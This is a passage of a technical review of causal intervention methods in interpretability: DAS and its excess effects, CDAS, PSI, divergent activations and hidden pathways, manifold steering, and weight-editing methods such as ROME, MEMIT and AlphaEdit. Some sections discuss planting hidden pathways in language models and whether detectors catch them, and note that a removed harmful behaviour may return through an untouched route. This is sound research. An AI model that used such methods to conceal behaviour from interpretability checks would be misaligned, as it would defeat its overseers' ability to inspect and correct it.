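Some of the benchmark's conclusions do not depend on the excess. In sentences such as "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught any", the benchmark paper traced the negation from "No" through "that" and "has" to "caught" across successive layers. Whole-state patching confirmed this path in Pythia-1b. But DAS also reported effects of 1.1 to 1.4 $T$ at "No" from layer 6 to layer 8, where the whole-state reference was at most 0.06 $T$. From the DAS results alone, a reader would think the network still relied on "No" at those layers.

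The released code also mixed up the token positions of the base and source on 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting this raised the scores of two simpler methods, linear probes and differences of means, nearly to the level of whole-state patching. DAS still scored highest.

Some published effects above 100% may just be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction reached 109.8% of the effect of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%.

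### Limits of the whole-state reference

The derivation assumes small changes. This assumption holds better at the readout than inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The route test avoids this problem by comparing measured effects, but it can miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more parts of a sentence together. The experiments used models without instruction tuning and trained only single directions inside the network. They tested swaps, so the figures do not carry over to steering or weight edits.

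Whole-state patching is also a better reference for some hypotheses than for others. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, the swap should reproduce the source's own answer, which is what copying everything tends to do. Other hypotheses require one variable to change while the rest stay fixed. Muratore and Mathis tested multiple-choice questions in which the base and source differed in both the position of the right option and the letters that labelled the options. Swapping the position should produce the base's letter at the source's position. DAS produced that letter in 77.3% of cases and whole-state patching in only 45.5%, partly because copying everything sometimes carried over the source's letter. Swapping part of the state should work better here than swapping all of it, so DAS's higher score does not by itself suggest that training inflated it.

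The reference also does not rule out two real signals that cancel within one site, as in the $x - x + x$ description of the toy network. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect. That is a good argument about what the site contributes, but a weaker one about what it stores.

### When an excess is harmless

Moving the output further than the network would is often an advantage for control. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where DAS had an excess, it also produced the source's answer significantly more often than whole-state patching did, with a median accuracy of 33% compared with 16% for patching. An operator who only wants the answer to change has no reason to give up the higher accuracy.

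The excess can still be a problem if the strength of the change matters. Suppose a model's logit for "great" is 2 higher than its logit for "terrible" on the base review and 2 lower on the source review, so $T$ is 4. Copying the source's readout gives odds of about 7 to 1 for "terrible". An effect of three times $T$ gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. IIA counts each as one success, but with the larger effect the model would almost never output "great", even when sampling.

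When an edit is meant to remove a harmful behaviour, training might suppress the behaviour through a route the network does not normally use for it and leave the original route intact. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this as an open question. If it happens, the behaviour could return on inputs where the new route has no effect.

An objective for control can also penalise unwanted changes directly. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) learns one number for each of many locations in a model. Its loss rewards the intended change, penalises changes to the probabilities of unrelated words, and favours altering few locations.

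### Matching the source run's output distribution

CDAS, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026 for steering, keeps the swap from DAS but changes what training rewards. They argue that maximising the probability of an answer makes steering prone to overfitting. CDAS instead compares the altered network's probabilities for every possible next word with those from the source run. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. If the source run gives an answer a probability of 80%, raising it from 80% to 95% in the altered network increases the loss.

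In the readout experiments, the CDAS loss gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 $T$, depending on the model, but individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 $T$. This variation is possible because the loss covers the whole vocabulary, so differences in words other than the answer can move the direction away from the one that best transfers the answer.

Inside the network, CDAS has the same problem as the squared error aimed at $T$, because its target is the source's output rather than what the site contributes. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, CDAS was off-route at 3,720 and cross-entropy at 4,300. Matching distributions limits overshooting but does not keep the intervention on a path the network uses.

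CDAS has an advantage for control because it needs no source input at run time. The operator sets the coordinate along the learned direction to a fixed value. Training uses contrasting prompts instead of labelled answers, but the loss does not reward pushing a behaviour beyond the level those prompts produce, so an operator who wants a stronger effect has to get it another way.

*LinEAS* (Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) rewards matching a target distribution of activations instead of outputs. It trains linear maps in several layers together so that, for example, activations on toxic text resemble those on non-toxic text. Earlier methods fitted each layer separately, which ignored how changing one layer affects later ones and caused unintended shifts on new inputs.

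### Taking the target from the frozen model

Muratore and Mathis's Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) method also takes its targets from the network's own output, but only for a short list of answers. The experimenter lists the possible answers and writes a rule for how a swap should change them. One of their prompts says that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and labels four colours X, C, P and A, with brown second. The list is those four letters in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's probabilities by position. If the source's right answer is fourth and the unaltered model gives it a probability of 80%, the model should give "A" a probability of 80% after the swap.

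Training still uses cross-entropy, but it compares the output with these probabilities instead of a single right answer. If the target for two possible answers is 80% and 20%, the loss is 0.50 when the output matches and 0.64 when it overshoots to 95% and 5%. Because it penalizes overshooting, the objective is closer to target-aimed than effect-seeking in Tanyel and Ayvaz's classification. But its target is again the source's output, so a low loss would not rule out an off-route effect.

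Muratore and Mathis compared four training targets on school science questions, using Gemma-2 2B. The model answered about 80% of the training questions correctly and, on those, gave its preferred option an average probability of 78%, so a target of 100% exceeds the model's own confidence. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace with each target and tested it on 589 held-out pairs, including 111 in which the model answered the source question wrongly. The table shows how often the altered model gave the same answer as the original model gave to the source question. The divergence measures how far the altered model's probabilities were from the original model's probabilities on the source question, with 0 for a perfect match.

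| Training target | Same answer, all pairs | Same answer, source answered wrongly | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities (PSI) | 94.8% | 85.9% | 0.020 |
| Model's top answer, with its confidence | 95.2% | 84.7% | 0.028 |
| Model's top answer at 100% | 92.9% | 79.3% | 0.117 |
| Correct answer at 100% | 92.4% | 72.1% | 0.090 |
| No intervention | 25.6% | 30.6% | 1.548 |

Most of the benefit came from preserving the model's level of confidence. The subspaces trained on targets of 100% made the model overconfident, and softening all the probabilities by a constant factor reduced their divergence by roughly a third to a half. The PSI subspaces needed almost no softening.

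Correct answers were the worst training target when the model had answered wrongly. The source activation then presumably carries the wrong answer, so training on the correct one rewards transferring something the activation does not contain. Correct answers are therefore a poor target for explanation, but they can suit other purposes. On the benchmark's own test, which keeps only questions the model gets right and scores against the correct answer, training on correct answers did slightly better than PSI (71.5% against 70.0%).

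PSI is also not clearly better than DAS at finding variables. With the same amount of training on one multiple-choice variable, PSI reached an IIA of 90.2% and DAS 91.7%. On RAVEL, PSI scored lower than DAS for all three city attributes in both models tested. The RAVEL list mixed continents, countries and languages, and the model spread its probability widely across it. When asked about the continent, the model's top entry was correct for only 43.8% of prompts, which limits the quality of a target taken from the model's answers.

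Its main advantage is control. Because the answers are listed in advance, the operator can request any mixture of them, including ones that no source input produces, such as an even split between two options. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is completely different, the controller that Muratore and Mathis trained together with the subspace missed the requested mixtures by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.18 for swapping from the most suitable real prompt and 0.44 for doing nothing.

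Results were weaker on a task about carrying in addition. For 47 + 28, the list contains 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. The model gave the requested sum a higher probability than the other listed sum 93.2% of the time, but when it wrote freely, it produced the requested sum only 63.7% of the time. The edit had shifted much of the probability to other numbers, leaving only 29% on the two listed sums.

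Adding a term that rewards probability on the listed answers raised their share of the probability to 66% and the success rate in free writing to 75.0%. But it also made the choice between the two sums less reliable, with the model preferring the requested sum in only 77.3% of two-way comparisons. The term is still worth adding if the operator cares about what the model writes.

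## Keeping altered activations close to ones the network produces

CDAS and PSI reward an output that matches the source run, but they do not limit the activation that produces it. A swap can therefore create an activation that no input produces, such as the state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network with three hidden units. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call these activations divergent, and call those the network computes on some real input natural. They studied how common divergent activations are and when such activations undermine a conclusion about the network.

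### How two natural activations make a divergent one

Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. The source lies on its right edge, at $c + (r, 0)$, and the base on its top edge, at $c + (0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives $c + (r, r)$. This point is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural activations of that class.

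Suppose we make a new point by taking some coordinates from one point in a convex shape and the rest from another. Grant and colleagues prove that the new point is always inside the shape only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. The same reasoning applies to the rotated coordinates that DAS learns, so its swaps are guaranteed to stay natural only if the copied part varies independently of the rest. A city's country and language, for example, do not vary independently.

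Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods moved language models' activations from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary, and the experimenter puts the rebuilt version back into the network. The third method was Boundless DAS. They used earth mover's distance (EMD), the average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Such methods often produce the expected answers anyway, and the researchers stress that this gap does not make the methods invalid.

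Networks also process mixtures of natural activations differently from natural activations themselves. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) built activations by taking each coordinate from a different natural activation. Natural activations usually get longer as they pass through a layer, but these mixtures shrank at many layers. After several more layers, their growth approached the natural rate, which the researchers interpret as error correction. Such correction could make some departures from natural activations harmless, but the result doesn't show that an activation returns to the state the experimenter intended.

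*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, a steered activation matches none that a prompt can produce, because there are only countably many prompts and therefore only countably many activations they can produce. The result covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means. A successful steering attack therefore doesn't prove that some prompt could put the model in the same state, though a prompt might still cause the same behaviour through a different state. The theorem applies to even tiny mismatches, so it doesn't measure how far steering moves an activation from those that prompts produce, or how much harm it does.

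### When a departure matters

The simplest harmless departure from the activations a network produces lies entirely in the null space of the next layer's weights, whereas the swaps that Makelov and colleagues studied also moved the activation in directions outside that space.

A departure can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose a coordinate $b$ is normally 1 when another coordinate $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high, and later layers use only the sign of $b$. Copying $b = 1$ into a run with a high $a$ creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

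Whether a departure from the activations the network produces is harmful also depends on the claim being made. If the departure cancels out before the output, it does not affect a claim about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about what an intermediate layer computes.

The harmful cases involve hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues use this term for any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour after an intervention. They give an example small enough to check by hand. Its activation $h$ has four coordinates and feeds three hidden units:

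$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network outputs "class A" if the score $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. Each class has two natural states. The experimenter subtracts the average class-B state from the average class-A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to the class-B states to turn them into class A.

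| State | Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

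The change flips both class-B states to class A, as intended. But B1 flips only because of the third unit, which is 0 for all four natural states. An experimenter who looked only at the network's answers would conclude that the added direction represents the class, although the network never separates the classes this way.

B2 flips through the first unit, which A1 also uses, so a check for newly active units would not flag B2. But B2's score of 0.25 comes entirely from the fourth coordinate, which is 0 in both class-A states. The mean difference removed only half of B2's original value in that coordinate, and the remainder pushed the first unit above its threshold.

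### A change that is harmless until the context changes

A hidden pathway can also leave the answer correct in one context and make it wrong in another, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network with a third class and a number $v$ that comes from the context:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1$$

The network outputs the class with the highest value, and the earlier class wins a tie. For B1 plus the difference, $u_3$ is 0.5, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C$ is $v - 0.5$. When $v = 0$, A and B tie, so the network outputs A, as the experimenter wanted. When $v = 1$, $y_C$ is 0.5, so the network outputs C.

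No natural state gives C at $v = 1$. The third unit is 0 in every such state, so $y_C$ is $v - 1$ and cannot be the largest output until $v$ exceeds 1.25. If every test used $v = 0$, the intervention would appear safe. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any departure outside the null space, but they accept that nobody can test every context.

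### Projecting onto the convex hull

One proposed safeguard moves the altered activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of the intended class's natural states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For class A, this is the line segment between A1 and A2, and both altered states project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The third unit is then inactive and the score is 0, so the network no longer outputs A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original flip came from the departure from natural states, not from a natural mechanism.

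The example does not support that conclusion, because the midpoint of the two class-A states scores 0 even without an intervention. Points on the segment have the form $(t, 1-t, 1, 0)$. The first unit is active only when $t$ is above 0.5 and the second only when $t$ is below 0.5, so the midpoint is the only point on the segment that the network does not assign to class A. The projection would therefore have removed the flip regardless of its cause.

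In this example, the convex hull contains infinitely many points, but only two of them are natural states. Projecting onto the hull prevents an intervention from going far outside a class, but the result can still be a state the network never produces, and the intervention can lose its intended effect.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Another approach is to penalise departures while training the map. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant introduced in earlier work, compares each altered activation with natural ones that have the values the swap should produce:

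1. For a base and a source, use the hypothesis to work out what value each variable should have after the swap.
2. Find natural inputs with those values and average their activations at the site. Call the average $h_{CL}$.
3. Perform the swap to get $\hat h$ and compute the usual DAS loss.
4. Add the penalty below and adjust the alignment map.

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert}, \qquad L_{total} = L_{DAS} + \varepsilon L_{CL}$$

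The first term of $L_{CL}$ penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The second step requires natural inputs with the right combination of values, which sometimes don't exist. For example, no real city can supply the target for a swap that changes the country of Paris to Japan but leaves its language as French. Averaging can also cause the same problem as the convex hull. In the ReLU network, the average of the two class-A states is the midpoint that scores 0.

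Grant and colleagues added the penalty to Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. Few inputs in the dataset had the exact values needed, so they generated an input for each swap. With small values of $\varepsilon$, EMD fell while IIA stayed the same or possibly improved. They make no such claim for larger values, which give the expected answer less weight in training. It is therefore worth plotting IIA against $\varepsilon$ before choosing a value.

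They also tested a version that penalises only departures within each variable's own subspace. The task was synthetic, with ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid and 16 extra dimensions of noise. Training on this penalty alone, with no reward for the right answer, gave an EMD of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA was 99.9% with the penalty and 99.7% with DAS.

The penalty gave higher IIA than the ordinary loss when the map had to transfer to new classes. The researchers trained maps on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and the other way round. Across 30 training runs, EMD explained 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes, and IIA fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EMD. But these runs used three different losses, so other differences between them could account for part of the relationship.

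Grant and colleagues acknowledge that moving altered activations closer to ones the network produces lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. They add that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, and that they know of no general method for doing so.

### Whether distance reveals a wrong mechanism

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations exceeds 2. This distance measures departures relative to the natural spread in each direction. The library labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score. The distance cutoff looks much too low for activations with many dimensions. With $d$ dimensions, the squared distance of natural activations averages $d$, so a cutoff of 2 would flag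 nearly all of them unless the software rescales the distance.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) more carefully compared altered activations with the natural variation at the same token positions. The altered activations' lengths stayed within 9 or 10% of the originals, about the natural range. Interventions at a neighbouring position caused similar departures but had much less effect on the confidence the model expressed. This is good evidence that general disruption did not cause the effect, but it does not rule out a hidden pathway specific to the position where the effect was larger.

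Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify hidden pathways by planting some in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added units to a later layer and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value any benchmark prompt produced, so no benchmark prompt activated the units but an intervention could. To test whether a successful intervention relied on the units, they switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

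One task was choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that". Two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

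Looking at later layers worked better. The paper's own test reruns the altered network while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refinement that considers combinations of neurons helped in some cases but was near chance in others.

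DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways worked by pushing neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. Liu and Chen then penalized DAS during training for moving later MLP activations away from those in natural runs with the intended answer. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

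That drawback seems small. The penalty raised the share of all swaps that succeeded mainly through the model's own mechanism from at most 1.5% to 83–85%. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, DAS rarely used the planted pathways in these runs, and the penalty changed success from 68–86% to 78–83%. The conditions favoured the penalty, though, because it acts on the same later activations that these pathways disturb. It also failed when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. Swaps then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the successes on the pronoun task still used a planted pathway.

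Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching, mean differences or DAS relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs did so when DAS could not use the strongest directions at the last token. Checking for out-of-range neurons would miss most pathways that keep each neuron within its range, since it caught at most 2.6% of the planted ones.

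### Moving along the data manifold

An experimenter can move an activation along a path that stays near natural activations, instead of correcting it afterwards. Natural activations often lie close to a curved surface, which researchers call the data manifold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a loop with the days in order.

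They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along this curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight line cut across the inside of the loop, and the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. On some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any intended answer near the line's midpoint. Across days, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

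Both paths end at the same activation, so an operator who follows the curve can still go all the way to Thursday. The choice of path matters for partial changes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar result when steering a model's estimate of the mean of a set of numbers. Outputs stayed closer to the target distribution along the manifold than along a straight line. However, Wurgaft and colleagues already knew the order of the concepts and measured only the next token. They leave open whether a behaviour such as refusal or flattery has a curve that could be fitted.

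Finlayson and colleagues moved activations in a straight line and adjusted only how far. They chose the steering strength separately for each input, so that the activation landed in the region the model uses for the target language. When steering from English to Chinese, this restriction strengthened the intended effect, producing 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than a fixed strength did.

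A learned model of natural activations can replace the fitted curve. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations to remove noise from them. After steering, they mixed the activation with an equal proportion of noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise, which moved the activation towards natural ones. At the same fluency, this step strengthened the effect of steering for traits such as flattery. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

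The clean-up also discards some information. When Luo and colleagues applied it to unsteered activations in Llama 8B, the model's loss at predicting text rose by 0.05, or by 0.09 in the version tuned to follow instructions. A sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20 and 0.22 respectively. An operator who steers only lightly could therefore lose more from the clean-up than they gain.

Restricting a steering vector to part of its components can also preserve most of its effect. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the part that most disrupts the model's attention. In the attention heads most at risk, the remaining part kept 88% of the full vector's gain on the target benchmark but caused 21% of its loss in general usefulness. When the researchers scaled the removed part up to the length of the remaining part, it also improved the target score but did far more damage. The lower damage therefore did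 not come only from using a weaker vector.

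## Limiting a weight edit to the chosen facts

A weight edit is permanent, so it has to change how a layer responds to one subject without changing how it responds to all the others. Several recent methods try to do this with a projection, which confines the edit to directions that other facts supposedly do not use. In theory this protects those facts completely, but in practice edits still affect them, and the effect grows as edits accumulate.

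### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

ROME edits the output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer, treating it as a lookup table. The layer's hidden vector $k$ is the key, and the value stored under it is $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear map can be read as a memory of this kind. The description alone therefore does not show that a network stores its facts in $W$.

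ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues take the subject's key $k_*$ from its last token, averaged over many prompts. For this key, the edit must add the difference between the new value $v_*$ and the current one, $r = v_* - Wk_*$. Adding a rank-one matrix $ab^{\top}$ to $W$ adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the output for every key $x$, so the edit stores the new fact if $a = r$ and $b\cdot k_* = 1$.

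Many vectors $b$ meet that condition. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME picks the one that adds the least variance to the layer's output on ordinary text. If $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over ordinary keys, this means minimising $b^{\top}Cb$, and the update is

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $C^{-1}$ moves the edit towards directions in which ordinary keys are small. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a mean square of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and $k_*$ is (1, 1). Then $b$ is about (0.01, 0.99). An ordinary key such as (1, 0.1) receives 11% of the change $r$, while the edited subject receives all of it. If $b$ pointed along $k_*$, the ordinary key would receive 55%.

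MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), edits many facts together. Let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and let $K_0$ hold a sample of keys to preserve, whose current values are $V_0 = WK_0$. MEMIT minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards storing the new facts, and the second penalises changing the preserved values. Setting the derivative to zero gives, with $R = V_1 - WK_1$,

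$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^{\top}\left(K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda K_0K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

ROME requires an edit to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error so that the edit disturbs the model less. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that this relaxation allows a closed-form solution for a whole batch of edits. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, usually layers 4 to 8 in Llama3-8B, and it handled about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods.

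Researchers now use ROME and MEMIT mainly as baselines, because both damage the model when edits are made one after another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J up to 2,000 times with MEMIT. Scores on neighbouring facts fell continuously, as they had with ROME, although almost three times fewer earlier edits were lost. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, found that Llama3-8B's scores on general benchmarks collapsed after about 400 edits with ROME and 800 with MEMIT. Good locality after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that the model will still work well after a thousand.

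### AlphaEdit's projection

With MEMIT, someone has to choose $\lambda$, and so decide how much damage to accept for each new fact. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove that choice. It uses a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a key lying in directions where the preserved keys have no component, so that $PK_0 = 0$. It then applies $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = V_0$$

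Every preserved key still maps to its old value, no matter how large $\Delta$ is or how many such edits follow. The penalty for changing preserved values would always be zero, so AlphaEdit drops it and keeps only a mild penalty on the size of the update.

Even an exact projection could make a fact hard or impossible to change, because an edit can act only on the part of the new key that remains after the projection, $Pk_*$. If that part is zero, no edit can change the fact. If it is small, the update has to be large, because moving the value by $r$ takes an update of size at least $\lVert r\rVert / \lVert Pk_*\rVert$.

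To find $P$, AlphaEdit collects keys from about 100,000 Wikipedia samples and computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which no sampled key has a component. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that in real models this matrix usually has no zero eigenvalues. The only projection that satisfies $PK_0 = 0$ is then $P = 0$, which makes every edit impossible. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a cutoff, typically 0.02, as zero.

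An edit can still change preserved values along directions that fall below the cutoff. Suppose the eigenvalues are scaled to be variances, and the preserved keys have mean 0 and variance 0.01 along some direction. This variance is below the cutoff, so $P$ treats the direction as unused, although a typical preserved key has a coordinate of about 0.1 there. Suppose also that the new subject's key has a coordinate of 0.2 in this direction, and the edit must move the subject's value by 1. If the edit uses only this direction, the update needs a size of 1 / 0.2 = 5. The same update moves the value of a typical preserved key by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, half the intended change.

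A real edit can spread over many directions and use a smaller update, but its unintended changes still accumulate over repeated edits. A hundred edits like this one would move the preserved value by about 5 if their effects pointed in unrelated directions, and by 50 if they all pointed the same way.

A second weakness is that even an exact null space would protect only the sampled keys and their linear combinations. The edit could still change a fact whose key has a component outside their span.

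### How much leaks in practice

Liu, Liu and Li measured leakage directly after each edit, as the size of $(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0$. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits on Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage was never zero and kept growing. It was often larger than MEMIT's, even in a version of AlphaEdit that also protects earlier edits.

This happens even though AlphaEdit was designed to leave preserved values unchanged, because it drops MEMIT's penalty on changes to those values and penalizes only the size of the update. Within its approximate null space, it therefore treats a direction with variance 0.019 the same as one with variance 0.00001.

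BetaEdit puts the penalty back inside the projection:

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta P K_0\rVert^2$$

It also protects the keys of all earlier edits, and recomputes $P$ from the enlarged set every 1,000 edits. The value of $\lambda$ matters again, although AlphaEdit was meant to remove the need to choose it. With $\lambda$ at 0 or 10, efficacy and locality on Llama3-8B both fell to nearly zero after 5,000 edits. With $\lambda$ at 10,000, locality was high but fewer edits succeeded.

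Liu and colleagues made their edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the model's top prediction. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on Llama3-8B, efficacy was 89.0% for BetaEdit, 87.1% for MEMIT and 0% for AlphaEdit. After 10,000, it was 73.2% for BetaEdit and 0% for every other method. The collapse depends on the model, since on GPT-J AlphaEdit still reached 82.6% after 10,000 edits, compared with 86.0% for BetaEdit and 27.2% for MEMIT.

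BetaEdit preserved general ability better than it preserved neighbouring facts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the edited Llama3-8B scored 60.1 after 300 edits and 57.4 after 10,000, while the collapsed models scored 10. But the share of neighbouring CounterFact facts it answered correctly fell by more than half, from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%, a loss that MMLU alone would not have revealed. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark that tests locality with unrelated questions, the share rose from 37.2% to 43.9%. The damage seems to fall mostly on facts that resemble the edited ones.

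How much projection contributes to BetaEdit's success is less clear. In these comparisons, MEMIT also protected earlier edits, and it reached its 87.1% without projection. BetaEdit scored 0% in the same test when it kept its penalty but used a projector that ignored earlier edits. The two runs may have used different penalty strengths, but the fixed projector evidently did not help here. It may have forced larger updates by restricting how each edit could change the weights. When Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT and two related editors a regularly updated projector, all three stayed effective for 10,000 edits.

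This is partly because protecting earlier edits also makes the total weight change smaller, which Liu and colleagues prove for edits that do not conflict. Two subjects often have overlapping keys, and an editor that ignores the first subject's key will push the weights along the shared direction twice.

If the edit acts at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", nearly every edit shares a key. Efficacy on Llama3-8B was then only 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% when the edits acted at the subject's token, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. Repeated edits to one subject could cause the same problem, but the usual benchmarks rarely include them.

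### Updating the null space, or taking it from the weights

EvoEdit updates the projector after every batch of edits. It projects the new keys with the current $P$, finds the directions $Q$ that they occupy in what is left, and removes those directions:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P - QQ^{\top}$$

If $P$ leaves three coordinates free and a new key uses the third, later edits can use only the first two. Updating $P$ this way takes much less computation than recomputing the null space from all past keys. With 500 single edits on Llama3-8B, EvoEdit took half as long as AlphaEdit, which never updates its projector.

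EvoEdit's benefit is clearest for old edits. Lyu and colleagues retested the first 100 edits after 2,000 edits. Accuracy on the edited prompts had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit. However, EvoEdit starts from the same kind of approximate null space as AlphaEdit and also omits the penalty on preserved values, so it does not address the leak into the model's original knowledge. Each key it protects can also remove a direction available to later edits.

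LOKI avoids collecting keys by using the null space of $W$ itself, which always exists because $W$ maps a longer vector to a shorter one. It trains the update by gradient descent and projects each step so that the edit responds only to the parts of a key that $W$ currently maps to zero. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing AlphaEdit's statistics for all 32 layers of Llama3-8B takes about 56 hours on one A100 processor, although AlphaEdit normally edits only five layers.

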